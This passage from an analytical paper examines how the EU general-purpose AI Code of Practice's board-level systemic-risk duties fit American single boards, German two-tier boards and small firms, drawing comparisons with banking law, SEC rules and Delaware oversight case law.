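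In such a company, two people could hold all four responsibilities. The founder who leads research would own the risk. The founder might also support and monitor its management, because the sentence about SMEs does not repeat the ban on combining that role with research, though it is unclear whether the ban still applies. One outside director, perhaps an investor's representative, could oversee the founder and lead the periodic assessment that replaces internal audit, so the director would rely mostly on their own work for assurance. A large company with a less capable model would need a committee or independent body, a separate risk executive and an auditor to qualify for the same presumption.

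In *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson (2025) objected to this way of thinking about the systemic risk rules in general, and urged the drafters to "focus on proportionality of risk, not scale of company". She argued that every organisation has a slight chance of creating systemic risk, so every one that makes AI products should monitor itself and be open to monitoring by others. That would cover far more companies than the Act's systemic risk rules do, but her point about size is sound for the few companies they cover, because a small staff may make a committee harder to fill without making a model less dangerous.

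A company of 30 people with three directors gains little from a committee made up of two of them, and a full-time internal auditor might have too little to do. In a company that small, one director with time and technical knowledge could oversee risk better than a committee that meets four times a year. These reasons support relief from the committee and auditor requirements, but they don't support letting the head of research monitor the risks that research creates.

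The final text requires even the lighter arrangements to be appropriate for the models' risks, a safeguard that the third draft did not attach to the presumption. The AI Office could therefore tell the laboratory in the example that one director is not enough for a model of that kind. But it would have to argue that an arrangement the Code expressly allows for small companies is unsuitable for this laboratory, and the drafters set no level of capability or risk at which the relief ends.

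## How have earlier laws made one board duty fit different kinds of board?

The Code's drafters took the term "management body" from the Digital Services Act, whose drafters had taken it from banking law. Banks in the EU have unitary boards, two-tier boards and several national variants, and they have argued with regulators for years about how a duty to supervise applies to each. Several of the doubts about the Code therefore came up earlier in banking, and banking law already has answers to some of them that the Code's drafters did not carry over.

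### One body with two functions

The Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 sets governance rules for EU banks, partly in response to the financial crisis of 2008. The European Banking Authority writes in its *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2025) that poor governance did not directly trigger the crisis, but weak oversight by boards contributed to it, and directors may not have understood the risks their banks were taking. Both main types of board failed. Governments had to rescue Royal Bank of Scotland, which had a unitary board, and Hypo Real Estate in Germany, which had a supervisory board. Lawmakers therefore had little reason to require all banks to adopt either model.

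The directive defines the board by what it does. The "management body" is the body or bodies, appointed under national law, that set a bank's strategy and overall direction and monitor management's decisions. It includes "the persons who effectively direct the business". The directive calls the same body the "management body in its supervisory function" when it oversees and monitors management's decisions.

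Where national law gives the two functions to different bodies, or to different members of one body, the directive requires the member state, rather than each bank, to identify who holds which function.

The Code's definition resembles this one, but two differences cause trouble. Under banking law, setting strategy is a job for the whole management body, so an outside director can vote on it without raising the doubt that arises under the Code about whether that director is an executive. The Code also leaves out the people who effectively direct the business. Including them could have let a senior executive without a board seat count as part of the management body, and would have made the Code's own example of a chief risk officer much easier to apply.

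Article 76 of the directive says what the supervisory function must be able to do:

- A significant bank must have a risk committee whose members hold no executive job at the bank and know enough to understand and monitor its risk strategy.
- The supervisory function and the risk committee decide what information about risk they receive, in what form and how often.
- The head of risk management can take a warning straight to the supervisory function, and the bank cannot dismiss that person without the supervisory function's approval.

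The Code has no equivalent of the rule on information, because it lets the company judge first what access is appropriate.

In the 2013 version of *Article 88 Governance arrangements*, the chair of the supervisory function may not also be the chief executive, unless the bank justifies the arrangement and its supervisor authorises it. Significant banks must also have a nomination committee without executives, except where national law gives the management body no part in choosing its members. Supervisors decide the first exception case by case, while the second follows automatically from company law.

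Lawmakers later removed the exception for chairs. Under amendments passed in 2024, the chair cannot be the chief executive, according to the European Association of Co-operative Banks' response to the 2025 consultation (EACB, 2025). The Code has no rule on who may chair the board or its risk committee.

### How the EBA's guidelines cover every structure

Under the directive, the EBA fills in the details through guidelines. These guidelines are not legally binding, but banks and their supervisors must make every effort to comply with them. The EBA intends them to cover "all existing board structures" without favouring any. In the guidelines, the supervisory function means whichever bodies or members hold that function under national law, and national supervisors may clarify who they are.

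The guidelines also reach some organisations in which the board is missing or has lost part of its role:

- **Owners who decide things themselves.** In some countries, shareholders or members take decisions that a board would normally take. The bank should then make sure that those decisions follow the rules for the management body as far as possible.
- **Branches of foreign banks.** A branch has no board of its own, so the EBA places similar duties on the two or more people who direct it. Supervisors can require a larger branch to set up a local management committee.

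The provision on owners is unusual because it applies to whoever makes the decision. The Code has no similar provision for a founder or parent company that decides a safety question before the board meets.

From August to November 2025, the EBA consulted on a revision of its 2021 guidelines on internal governance. The final version will replace them two months after its publication in all EU languages, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's note *European Banking Authority Publishes Final Revised Guidelines On Internal Governance* (2026), dated 25 November.

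One change to the guidelines bears directly on the Code's problem with executives who have no board seat. The 2021 guidelines treated people to whom the board had delegated executive work, such as a chief executive or an executive committee, as part of the management function. The new guidelines include anyone who effectively directs the business. In 2017 the banks' main trade association wanted the guidelines to confirm that senior managers belonged to the management function. In 2025 EACB, which represents cooperative banks, argued nearly the opposite, noting that in some countries the chief executive alone is legally responsible for running the bank and senior managers are subordinates.

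The EBA's test depends on a person's actual role rather than their title. At an AI developer, a chief risk officer who helps run the company would probably pass it. A vice president who looks after the safety framework but has no say in wider decisions probably would not, although the Code names such a person as an example.

### The banks' objections

The European Banking Federation (EBF), which represents national banking associations, made the most basic objection while the EBA was drafting an earlier version. EBF (2017) argued that company law treats a one-tier board as "one unique and inseparable body", in which every member takes part in every decision with the same rights and legal liability. Requiring the supervisory function to act independently of the management function would therefore mean expecting people to be independent of themselves. In the federation's view, giving supervision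 to the non-executive members would not help, because company law recognises no real separation between them and the executives.

The argument is right about liability but goes too far on how boards can work. Directors who share responsibility for every decision can still divide the preparation, and a committee of non-executives can question the head of risk without the chief executive in the room. The federation partly conceded this in the same document, noting that on unitary boards a committee may carry out some of the management body's functions. By then, the directive had for several years required significant banks, including those with a single board, to have non-executive risk committees.

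The objection still holds in a weaker form, because non-executive directors usually vote on the strategy whose risks they later oversee and so have a stake in finding it sound. A committee can reduce this problem but not remove it, and every unitary board has it, whatever the law calls the board's members. German supervisory boards have less of this problem because they do not run the company, although they may have to approve major transactions.

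The EBA has kept the two functions, replying that the guidelines describe roles and leave the allocation of powers to national law. This reply clarifies the terms but does not make a single board operate as two. EBF (2025) raised the point again, saying that where one body holds both functions, it "is not feasible to individualise responsibilities" by giving duties to non-executive members. Another submission, *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, asked the EBA to accept one-tier boards and chairs with executive functions as legitimate where national law allows them.

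The cooperative banks had a different concern. They said that in many countries the supervisory function is a body that decides collectively, and that the guidelines should not make its members individually accountable, directly or indirectly. They gave France as an example, where company law makes the body responsible as a whole. Their concern arose from a new requirement in the 2024 amendments for written statements of individual roles and a *mapping of duties*, a record of who does what across the bank.

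The amended directive requires individual statements only for members of the management function, senior managers and the holders of certain key posts. But according to the cooperative banks, the mapping provisions in the EBA's draft guidelines covered every member of the management body, and the EBA said when it announced the consultation that "each member of the management body" would have a documented statement. The final guidelines follow the directive on individual statements, so supervisory members do not need one. The EBA also shortened the list of what the mapping must contain. A&O Shearman notes that a statement does not release executives from their collective duties.

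The cooperative banks thus got much of what they wanted on individual statements, but another of their requests matters more to companies outside the EU. Under the 2021 guidelines, national supervisors were to take account of company law and, where necessary, specify which body or members held each function. The draft deleted this sentence, and the cooperative banks "strongly" objected because the sentence served as a reminder to supervisors that national law comes first. The EBA's explanatory text kept a softer version, under which supervisors "may clarify" the matter. A&O Shearman's list of the EBA's concessions does not mention the deleted sentence.

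The Code's relief for small companies lets them rely "primarily" on one supervisory member to oversee systemic risk, which is close to the individual duty that the cooperative banks resisted. In a country with collective responsibility, the other members would remain responsible for that person's work, and the word "primarily" allows for this. But they might pay less attention once a colleague has the task. A company could reduce this risk by having the designated member report regularly to the full body, though the Code does not require it.

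Neither side offered much evidence about results. The EBA states that sound governance helped some banks through the crisis "significantly better than others", but presents this as a general lesson, without figures. The associations argued from company law and cost. Experience in banking shows that one duty can apply to many kinds of board for more than a decade, but it is weaker evidence on whether single boards supervise as well as separate ones.

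### Online platforms, cybersecurity and digital resilience

Later EU laws borrowed the banking vocabulary but mostly dropped the division between functions.

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each provider must have a compliance function independent of its operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the management body, can warn it about systemic risks and cannot be removed without its approval. The management body must review the company's risk policies at least once a year and give risk management enough time and resources. At least five of the nine main AI developers belong to groups with such a service: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose group owns the social network X.

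Much of this wording follows Article 76 of the banking directive, but it changes who approves a dismissal. At a bank, the supervisory function must approve the dismissal of the head of risk, whereas at a platform the whole management body approves the dismissal of the head of compliance. Executives on the board may therefore vote on removing someone who warned about them. The act does not define "management body" and refers only to that of the provider, which may be the Irish subsidiary of an American group.

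The NIS2 Directive of 2022, on cybersecurity, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, as well as cloud computing. Management bodies must approve the company's cybersecurity measures, oversee how the company carries them out and take training, and member states must ensure that they can be held liable for breaches. The directive doesn't define "management body" either, so member states have had to choose what it means. Germany's law puts the duty on a company's managers, so in a two-tier company it falls to the management board. "Management body" can therefore mean the executives under a cybersecurity law but their supervisors under the Code.

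The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and many other financial companies to manage the risk of computer system failures. The management body must approve and oversee the arrangements for managing this risk, set the budget and bear ultimate responsibility. Its members must also keep their knowledge up to date. The act defines "management body" by reference to the existing laws for each kind of financial company and adds a catch-all for "equivalent persons who effectively run the entity", which makes the duty hard to avoid for a company without an ordinary board.

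Giving a duty to the whole management body avoids the one-tier objection, because it does not require anyone to be independent of themselves. But it does not ensure that the people who check the executives are non-executives. The Code's second draft took this approach. The final text returned to banking law's division between management and supervision, but left out most of the rules that banking law uses to protect the supervisors.

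### An American duty on German boards

In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required companies listed on US stock exchanges to have an independent audit committee. The committee had to hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and its members had to be directors who took no other fees from the company. Congress wrote the act with American unitary boards in mind, but the exchanges also listed companies from Germany, Japan, Italy and elsewhere.

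The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote Rule 10A-3 in 2003 to put the requirement into effect. It could have exempted foreign companies, but instead dealt with the main conflicts one by one.

For a foreign company with a two-tier board, the rule defines "board of directors" as the supervisory or non-management board. The audit committee therefore comes from the supervisory board, and the company does not need to create a new body.

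Some of the members whom employees elect to German supervisory boards are salaried employees of the company. A strict reading of the ban on fees would have kept them off the audit committee. The SEC's rule exempts an employee who is not an executive officer and who holds the seat under home-country law, the company's governing documents, a collective agreement or a similar requirement. The SEC reasoned that such employees can provide an independent check on management. This is plausible because their colleagues, rather than the chief executive, usually choose them, but they may still hesitate to criticise managers who control their careers.

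A person connected with a controlling shareholder would normally fail the independence test. A foreign company may still let one such person attend the committee as an observer, but that person cannot vote or act as chair. Neither the person nor the shareholder may be an executive officer.

Some countries give shareholders the final choice of auditor. The rule does not change this, but if the company recommends a candidate, the audit committee must make the recommendation.

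Some Italian and Japanese companies have a body of statutory auditors instead of an audit committee. The rule accepts this only if home-country law or listing rules require or expressly permit the body and set standards for its independence. The body must be at least partly separate from the board of directors, management must not elect it, and no executive officer may sit on it. It must also oversee the outside auditor as far as local law allows.

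A company that uses the exemption for statutory auditors must disclose this and assess whether the exemption would materially harm the committee's ability to act independently. The same applies to the exemptions for employees and owners' observers. Investors can therefore see which companies depart from the standard model. An exchange can delist a company that neither follows the model nor qualifies for an exemption.

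The Code's option of a "suitable independent body" lacks conditions like those the SEC set for boards of auditors. The SEC specified who may not choose a board of auditors, who may not sit on it and what it must do.

Rule 10A-3 is good evidence that a regulator can identify the right people in each kind of company, but weaker evidence that those people will do the harder job of overseeing systemic risk well. Overseeing an auditor is a narrow task, and anyone can check who hired the firm and who approved its fees, whereas overseeing systemic risk requires judgement about tests and models that change every few months.

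### What the Code took and what it left out

The table compares the drafting techniques in these laws with the Code.

| Technique | Earlier laws that use it | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| The duty follows a function, whatever the body's name | Banking directive | Yes |
| A public authority says which body counts | Banking directive, through member states; Rule 10A-3, through the SEC | No |
| Executives cannot sit on the overseeing committee | Banking directive; Rule 10A-3 | Only by implication |
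| The law sets conditions for a substitute body | Rule 10A-3 | Only "suitable" and "independent" |
| The head of risk or compliance has protection from dismissal | Banking directive; Digital Services Act | No |
| Overseers decide what information they receive | Banking directive | No |
| The company discloses that it uses an exception | Rule 10A-3 | Only to the AI Office, in its Framework |

Bank supervisors also assess whether members of the management body are suitable for their posts, and they can object to a candidate or seek the removal of someone already in office. The AI Office has no comparable power over the directors of an AI developer. Such a power would be hard to add through a voluntary code, because companies could refuse to sign it, and the AI Act itself has no provisions on directors.

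Detailed guidance for each board structure would have been more feasible, and its absence may reflect how few companies are subject to the systemic risk rules. The cooperative banks alone include about 2,500 local banks, so written guidance saves their supervisors from answering the same question repeatedly. The AI Office can instead discuss each structure with the company concerned. This is quicker, but the answers may stay private, in which case other developers with unusual boards cannot learn from them.

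The Code's drafters kept the banking directive's reliance on national law but left out the requirement that member states identify which bodies or members of a bank's board hold each function. Bank supervisors can also clarify who holds them. For a company incorporated in Delaware or Texas, "national law" means American state law, which does not divide a board into executive and supervisory functions. No American authority is responsible for making that division for an EU code, so the company makes it itself unless the AI Office steps in.

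## How does the duty apply to a US company with a single board?

American company law divides the running of a company between directors and officers. At an American developer, most of the people the Code expects to manage systemic risk would be officers, so how well the duty fits depends largely on whether officers can count as members of the management body.

### Directors, officers and committees

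Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a company's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". At large companies, officers run the business under the board's direction.

Officers are senior executives such as the chief executive, the finance chief and, at an AI developer, usually the head of research. Section 142 of the same statute requires every company to have officers. The bylaws or the board set their titles, their duties and how they are chosen. An officer does not need a seat on the board, and at many listed companies only the chief executive has one.

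The board can delegate work to committees, whose members must all be directors. A committee can use any power the board gives it, with some exceptions, such as changing the bylaws. A board could therefore authorise a safety committee to stop the release of a model, and the committee's decision would bind the company without a vote of the full board. The statute does not require any company to do this.

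Two details of these rules affect the Code:

- **A committee can have one member.** A large Delaware company that wants the presumption of fulfilment could appoint one director as its "specific committee" and satisfy the wording, which would give it much the same arrangement that the Code reserves for small companies. Even with three members, the company can set the quorum at one-third, so that a single director can act alone. The main obstacle is the Code's condition that arrangements must be appropriate for the risks.
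- **A council of outside experts is not a board committee.** Scientists who are not directors can advise the board, but they cannot exercise its powers as a committee does. A company that wants its council to have real authority can write this into its certificate of incorporation, its founding document, which may assign the board's powers to other people. The Code accepts a "suitable independent body" without requiring this step.

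### Can an officer be a member of the management body?

The Code's examples of executive members include a head of research, who at an American company is an officer and rarely a director. On a *literal reading*, only directors are members, because state law puts the board in charge of the company. On a *functional reading*, the members include the senior officers who run the company.

On the literal reading, a Delaware company's officers are not a management body. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes the management body in its glossary as "a corporate organ", and in the recitals Signatories accept the glossary's definitions. Delaware officers hold individual posts and do not decide matters by voting together, so they are not an organ. The drafting history also supports this reading, because the Code drops the third draft's reference to "top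 management levels", and lawyers usually assume that new wording has a new meaning.

The functional reading relies on other parts of the same definition, which includes "day-to-day management" in the executive function. Officers, unlike outside directors, do this work. They also hold their posts under national law, or at least under the state law that takes its place, because section 142 requires the company to have officers.

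The Code's five levels of the organisation are another reason to count officers as members of the management body in its executive function. The level below that body is the "relevant operational teams". If officers are not members, the executive level consists of the chief executive alone, and the head of research at a company with thousands of staff is on the same level as the engineers who run the tests. That would be strange, because the Measure is meant to spread responsibility across the organisation.

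The Code's examples are the best evidence of what its drafters meant. A chief risk officer sits on the management board of many German banks, and a head of research might sit on that of a German manufacturer. But a vice president responsible for the safety framework, another of the examples, would hardly ever have a board seat in Germany or the United States, so the literal reading leaves that example with almost no use in any system. The drafters added the vice president example while narrowing the definition, so they probably did not think they had excluded senior managers.

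The functional reading is therefore better, but it has a drawback. Under Measure 8.2, the management body oversees resources. If the head of research belongs to that body, they help oversee how much computing power the safety teams get, even though their own projects compete for it. The AI Office could avoid this by reading Measure 8.2 as giving that oversight to the supervisory function.

The functional reading also needs a lower limit, which US securities law could supply. The SEC's definition of an "executive officer" covers the president, any vice president in charge of a principal business unit, division or function, and anyone else who makes policy for the company. Listed companies already use this definition to decide whose pay and share dealings they must disclose. Heads of research and chief risk officers would normally qualify. The vice president in the Code's example would qualify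 only if safety was a principal function or the post involved making policy. The SEC's test is close to the one in the EU's banking guidelines.

### A company with nine directors

Suppose a large developer has nine directors. The chief executive is the only employee among them, and the other eight have no connection to the company beyond their board seats. The head of research, the head of product and the chief risk officer all report to the chief executive. The chief risk officer has a separate staff and does not build or sell models. The head of internal audit reports to the board.

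The company wants the presumption of fulfilment, so it follows the arrangements the Code lists as closely as it can. The table shows the result on each reading.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Literal reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A safety committee of four outside directors | Fits | Fits |
| Ownership | Head of research and head of product | Does not fit, but the chief executive could be the owner | Fits |
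| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Does not fit, and no director can take over | Fits |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Fits | Fits |

Oversight and assurance cause no difficulty over membership. The four committee members are directors, and the Code lets any "relevant party" provide assurance.

The company can still assign an owner if the duty is read literally. The chief executive is a director and is responsible for research and products, so the company could name the chief executive as the owner and treat the heads of research and products as the "operational managers" to whom an owner delegates. The practical drawback is that the chief executive probably knows less about the test results than the head of research does, and has many other responsibilities.

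The literal reading fails for the support and monitoring role. The chief executive cannot hold it because they run research and products. An outside director who took it would have to conduct risk assessments, which is executive work, and then supervise their own work. With this one role vacant, the company loses the presumption for all of Measure 8.1.

The company could fix the problem by giving the chief risk officer a seat on the board, which would then have ten directors, two of them employees. This would satisfy the literal reading but add less independence than it seems to. Shareholders decide whether someone remains a director, but the chief executive may still be able to dismiss the same person as chief risk officer, unless the board has reserved that decision for itself. The chief risk officer would also vote on the plans that the job requires them to check.

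A smaller change would be a board resolution that names the three executives as officers, describes their duties in the Code's terms, gives the chief risk officer direct access to the safety committee and requires the committee's consent to dismiss that officer. Section 142 leaves officers' duties and terms of office to the bylaws and the board, so the board could do this without a shareholder vote unless the bylaws conflict with it. The resolution would not satisfy the literal reading, but it would give the AI Office good reasons to accept the functional one, because each executive would hold a post that the board defined and controls.

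The AI Office could settle the matter for every American company by stating in its guidance on the AI Act that the executive function includes senior officers whom the board appoints. Under the Code's recitals, Signatories are to follow that guidance when they interpret the chapter. Until the AI Office says this, the company can also give up the presumption and explain in its Framework why its arrangements suit its structure. The explanation would be short, and the AI Office seems very unlikely to reject it only because the chief risk officer has no vote on the board.

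### Microsoft

Microsoft's board is much like the one in the example. In 2025 its only employee director was Satya Nadella, who was both chief executive and chair. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington, so Delaware's statute does not govern it, but under Washington law officers also run the company under the board's authority, and the board can appoint committees of directors.

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee is responsible for overseeing the company's responsible AI policies and programmes and giving guidance on them. The committee is made up of directors, so in form it fits the Code's first arrangement.

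The committee's subject fits the duty less well. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's term for a broad set of aims that includes fairness, privacy and accessibility. A committee could spend all its time on these and never ask how the company tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Code requires oversight of the "processes and measures" for systemic risk specifically, so a company in this position would be safer if the committee's charter named systemic risk and listed the reports the committee receives. The committee also covers environmental and public policy, so it may have little time for either responsible AI or systemic risk.

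Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) leaves decisions about deploying models with potentially dangerous capabilities to executive officers or their delegates, which matches the functional reading almost word for word. On the literal reading, Microsoft would have the same gap as the nine-director company, because its only executive director also runs the business that creates the risk. The drafters probably did not intend one of the world's largest companies to have to change its board to use the presumption.

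### The oversight duty that American directors already owe

Directors of Delaware companies have had a legal duty of oversight since long before the AI Act. Shareholders enforce it by suing the directors on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Lawyers call these *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. The court wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for reporting problems to them.

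In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a case about the bank AmSouth, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and defined two grounds of liability. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases, Compliance Week notes, the directors must have known that they were not doing their duty, so negligence is not enough. The distinction matters because a Delaware company can waive damages for directors' carelessness in its certificate of incorporation, but not for bad faith.

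For years, hardly any such claim got past its first hearing. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an important exception. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had a listeria contamination in 2015 that investigators linked to three deaths, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* (2019). Managers had received test reports showing listeria in some plants. The board's minutes contained no discussion of these reports, according to the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*.

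In *Marchand II v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court treated food safety as one of Blue Bell's central compliance issues because the company sold only ice cream. The court let the shareholders' case proceed because, on their account, the board had no committee for food safety and no process of its own for dealing with it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed federal food rules, but the court answered that nominal compliance "does not imply that the board implemented a system" of its own (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, 2019). Directors have wide discretion over the design of the system, but the court's "bottom-line requirement" is that they must try to have one (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

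Two years later, the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to the crashes of two 737 Max aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The judge, Morgan Zurn, found that on the facts alleged the board had not made "any good faith effort to implement and oversee a board-level system" for safety, as Fortune (2021) reported. She let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports.

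The Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), a case about sexual harassment at the company. It held that officers must oversee their own areas, make a good faith effort to set up information systems there, and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. Their responsibility is generally limited to those areas, but they cannot ignore credible evidence that the company is breaking the law elsewhere. A chief executive or chief compliance officer probably oversees the whole company, while a finance chief oversees only finance, according to a legal note on Mondaq. By analogy, a chief risk officer's duty would probably cover every team that creates systemic risk, and a head of research's duty would cover research.

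This ruling gives some support to the functional reading. Delaware courts hold officers to the same fiduciary duties as directors and divide responsibility among officers by area, much as the Code does among executive members.

### What the American duty adds to the Code

The American duty is binding, and Delaware directors owe it whether or not their company signs the Code.

Delaware law also partly fills the gap the drafters left when they dropped the rule about sending Framework assessments to the board. Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office but don't have to tell their own directors. After *Marchand*, a board is at legal risk if it never hears about such incidents because it has no system for learning of them. After the McDonald's ruling, an officer who deliberately keeps them from the board is also at legal risk.

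The two sets of rules may work together. A Framework assessment must list any instances in which the company did not follow its Framework, and the reasons. If directors received this list and ignored it, a *Caremark* claim against them would be much easier to bring, because the list would be evidence of what they knew. Cautious directors therefore have a reason not to ask for the assessment. They would still need some reporting system, but Delaware law largely lets them choose which reports they receive.

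Whether the duty covers AI systemic risk depends on the company. The successful cases concerned risks at the centre of the business, where the company also had legal obligations. A developer that sells only AI models is in a similar position to Blue Bell. Microsoft and Amazon earn money in many other ways, so their directors could more easily argue that AI safety was one risk among many, although Boeing also had several businesses. Courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to foresee ordinary business risks. Article 55 of the AI Act strengthens the case for liability because it makes much of systemic risk a matter of legal compliance. According to the European Commission, the Code itself imposes no further obligations.

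### Where the American duty is weaker

The main weakness is the standard of fault, which in Delaware is bad faith. A board that holds two short meetings a year on systemic risk, misunderstands the test results and approves a dangerous release has tried to oversee the risk but done it badly. Under the Code, the AI Office could ask whether that oversight was appropriate for the risk, but a Delaware court would almost certainly dismiss a claim against the directors. In the McDonald's case, the allegation that the officer had overseen risk management inadequately failed for this reason, and only the claim of bad faith went forward.

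Before shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, they must normally ask the board to sue, unless a majority of the directors could not decide the question fairly. The court dismissed the McDonald's case in March 2023, including the claims that the directors had failed in their oversight (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). Even the claim against the officer was dismissed, because of the rule about asking the board first (Duane Morris, 2023). In most cases, then, the board decides whether to sue a head of research who concealed a failed safety test, and a board that had missed the problem might not want a trial about it.

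The most recent decision goes further in directors' favour. On 13 August 2026, Zurn, by then a justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, dismissed a second oversight suit over safety at Boeing. She held that directors are not liable if they reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties, according to a note on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The law firm that wrote the note represented Boeing and may have read the ruling as broadly as possible. If the note is right, adopting the Code's listed arrangements could protect directors in Delaware as well as in the EU. A committee that meets the Code's terms would be good evidence that its members believed they were doing their job, even if they did it poorly.

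Directors are also protected when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, provided that they reasonably believe the matter is within the officer's competence and that the company chose the officer with reasonable care. This is sensible because outside directors cannot rerun a model's safety tests, but it makes the quality of oversight depend a good deal on whether the chief risk officer can report bad news without losing the job. Neither Delaware law nor the Code protects the officer from being dismissed for doing so.

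Finally, the duty exists for the company's benefit. Zurn acknowledged that the passengers and their families were the main victims of the 737 Max crashes, but the suit was over the billions of dollars that Boeing and its investors lost. If a model caused great harm to the public and little loss to its developer, shareholders would have almost nothing to claim. This mismatch is larger for AI than for ice cream, because systemic risk is by definition a risk of harm to society, while an ice cream company that poisons its customers soon loses them.

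### Do risk committees and chief risk officers reduce risk?

The Code's arrangements are based on the assumption that a committee and a separate risk executive make a difference. Most of the evidence on this comes from American banks, and it is stronger for the executive than for the committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was an executive officer, was among its best-paid executives and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. It also scored higher if its risk committee met often and had members with financial experience. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, better results and lower *tail risk*, which is the risk of extreme losses.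 Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next. The score did not depend on whether the chief risk officer was a director, so the findings give no reason to require that the officer have a board seat.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied more than 300 US banks, though they had details of the chief risk officer's position for only some of them. Banks where this officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. The Code does not specify who the risk executive should report to.

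Neither study shows that the arrangements caused the better results. Cautious banks may be more likely to appoint a powerful chief risk officer. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test, because it required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and colleagues, 2024) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and found no effect on risk from either the committee or the officer.

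Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues (2021) similarly found in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* that setting up a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that a committee can still be valuable because it is meant to help the board take the right amount of risk for the bank, which may not be less than it already takes.

The later findings are more relevant to the Code, because a developer that creates a committee to get the presumption is more like a bank that the law forced to create one than a bank that chose to. The developer could have every post on the Code's list and behave as before. But the banks in these studies already had government examiners, so a new committee may have added little. AI developers have much less outside supervision, so a committee could matter more to them.

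Other differences make it harder to apply the results to AI. A bank can compare its risk estimates with years of data on loans and market prices, and its directors can see fairly soon when the estimates are wrong. AI developers have little such data on catastrophic misuse, and a chief risk officer may not be able to prove that a warning is right. The studies also measured the banks' own losses. Even if a strong chief risk officer reliably protected shareholders, they might do less about risks that fall mainly on the public, unless the board made those risks part of the job.

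## How does the duty apply to companies with a separate supervisory board, or with no required board?

The Code fits American companies awkwardly because most of their senior managers do not sit on the board. A German stock corporation avoids this problem because its senior managers form their own board, which a second board oversees. Other companies, including Mistral, the best-known European developer, are subject to almost no board requirements.

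No company known to provide a model with systemic risk had a German-style two-tier board in December 2026. Seven of the nine main developers have an American single board, and the other two, Mistral and DeepSeek, have French and Chinese legal forms. The drafters' examples of such models, in the statement that Future of Life Institute reproduces, were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from American companies. The German case is therefore hypothetical for now, but it shows how the duty would apply in a system whose governing bodies match the Code's terms.

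### The German stock corporation

Germany's Stock Corporation Act separates the roles of the two boards. Under section 76, the management board runs the company "on its own responsibility", so it does not take orders from the shareholders or the supervisory board. Under section 111, the supervisory board oversees the managers and may inspect the company's books and hire experts, but it may not take over management.

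Section 105 bans people from sitting on both boards, with one exception. A supervisory board member may stand in for a missing manager for up to a year, but cannot act as a supervisor during that time.

Lexology's *Corporate Governance* (2022) explains that much of the supervisory board's power comes from choosing the managers, which shareholders cannot do themselves. Managers serve for up to five years at a time. The supervisory board can dismiss them early only for a serious reason, such as a gross breach of duty or a shareholders' vote of no confidence. Because the chief executive cannot dismiss managers, a chief risk officer who sits on the management board has much better protection than an American one, but the same rule also protects a reckless head of research.

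The act also requires managers to report to their overseers on business policy and planning at least once a year, and on the state of the business every quarter. The supervisory board can demand a report on the company's affairs at any time, and a single member can demand one on the whole board's behalf. The Code gives overseers a weaker right to information.

Section 91 requires managers to set up a system for the early detection of threats to the company's survival. Listed companies must also have internal control and risk management systems. Like the American duty of oversight, these duties exist to protect the company, not the public.

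Stock corporations and partnerships limited by shares must have two boards, according to *Corporate Governance in Germany* by Redenius-Hövermann, Strenger and Bernhardt. A European company (SE) may choose one board or two, and most German SEs have chosen two.

### Five managers and twenty supervisors

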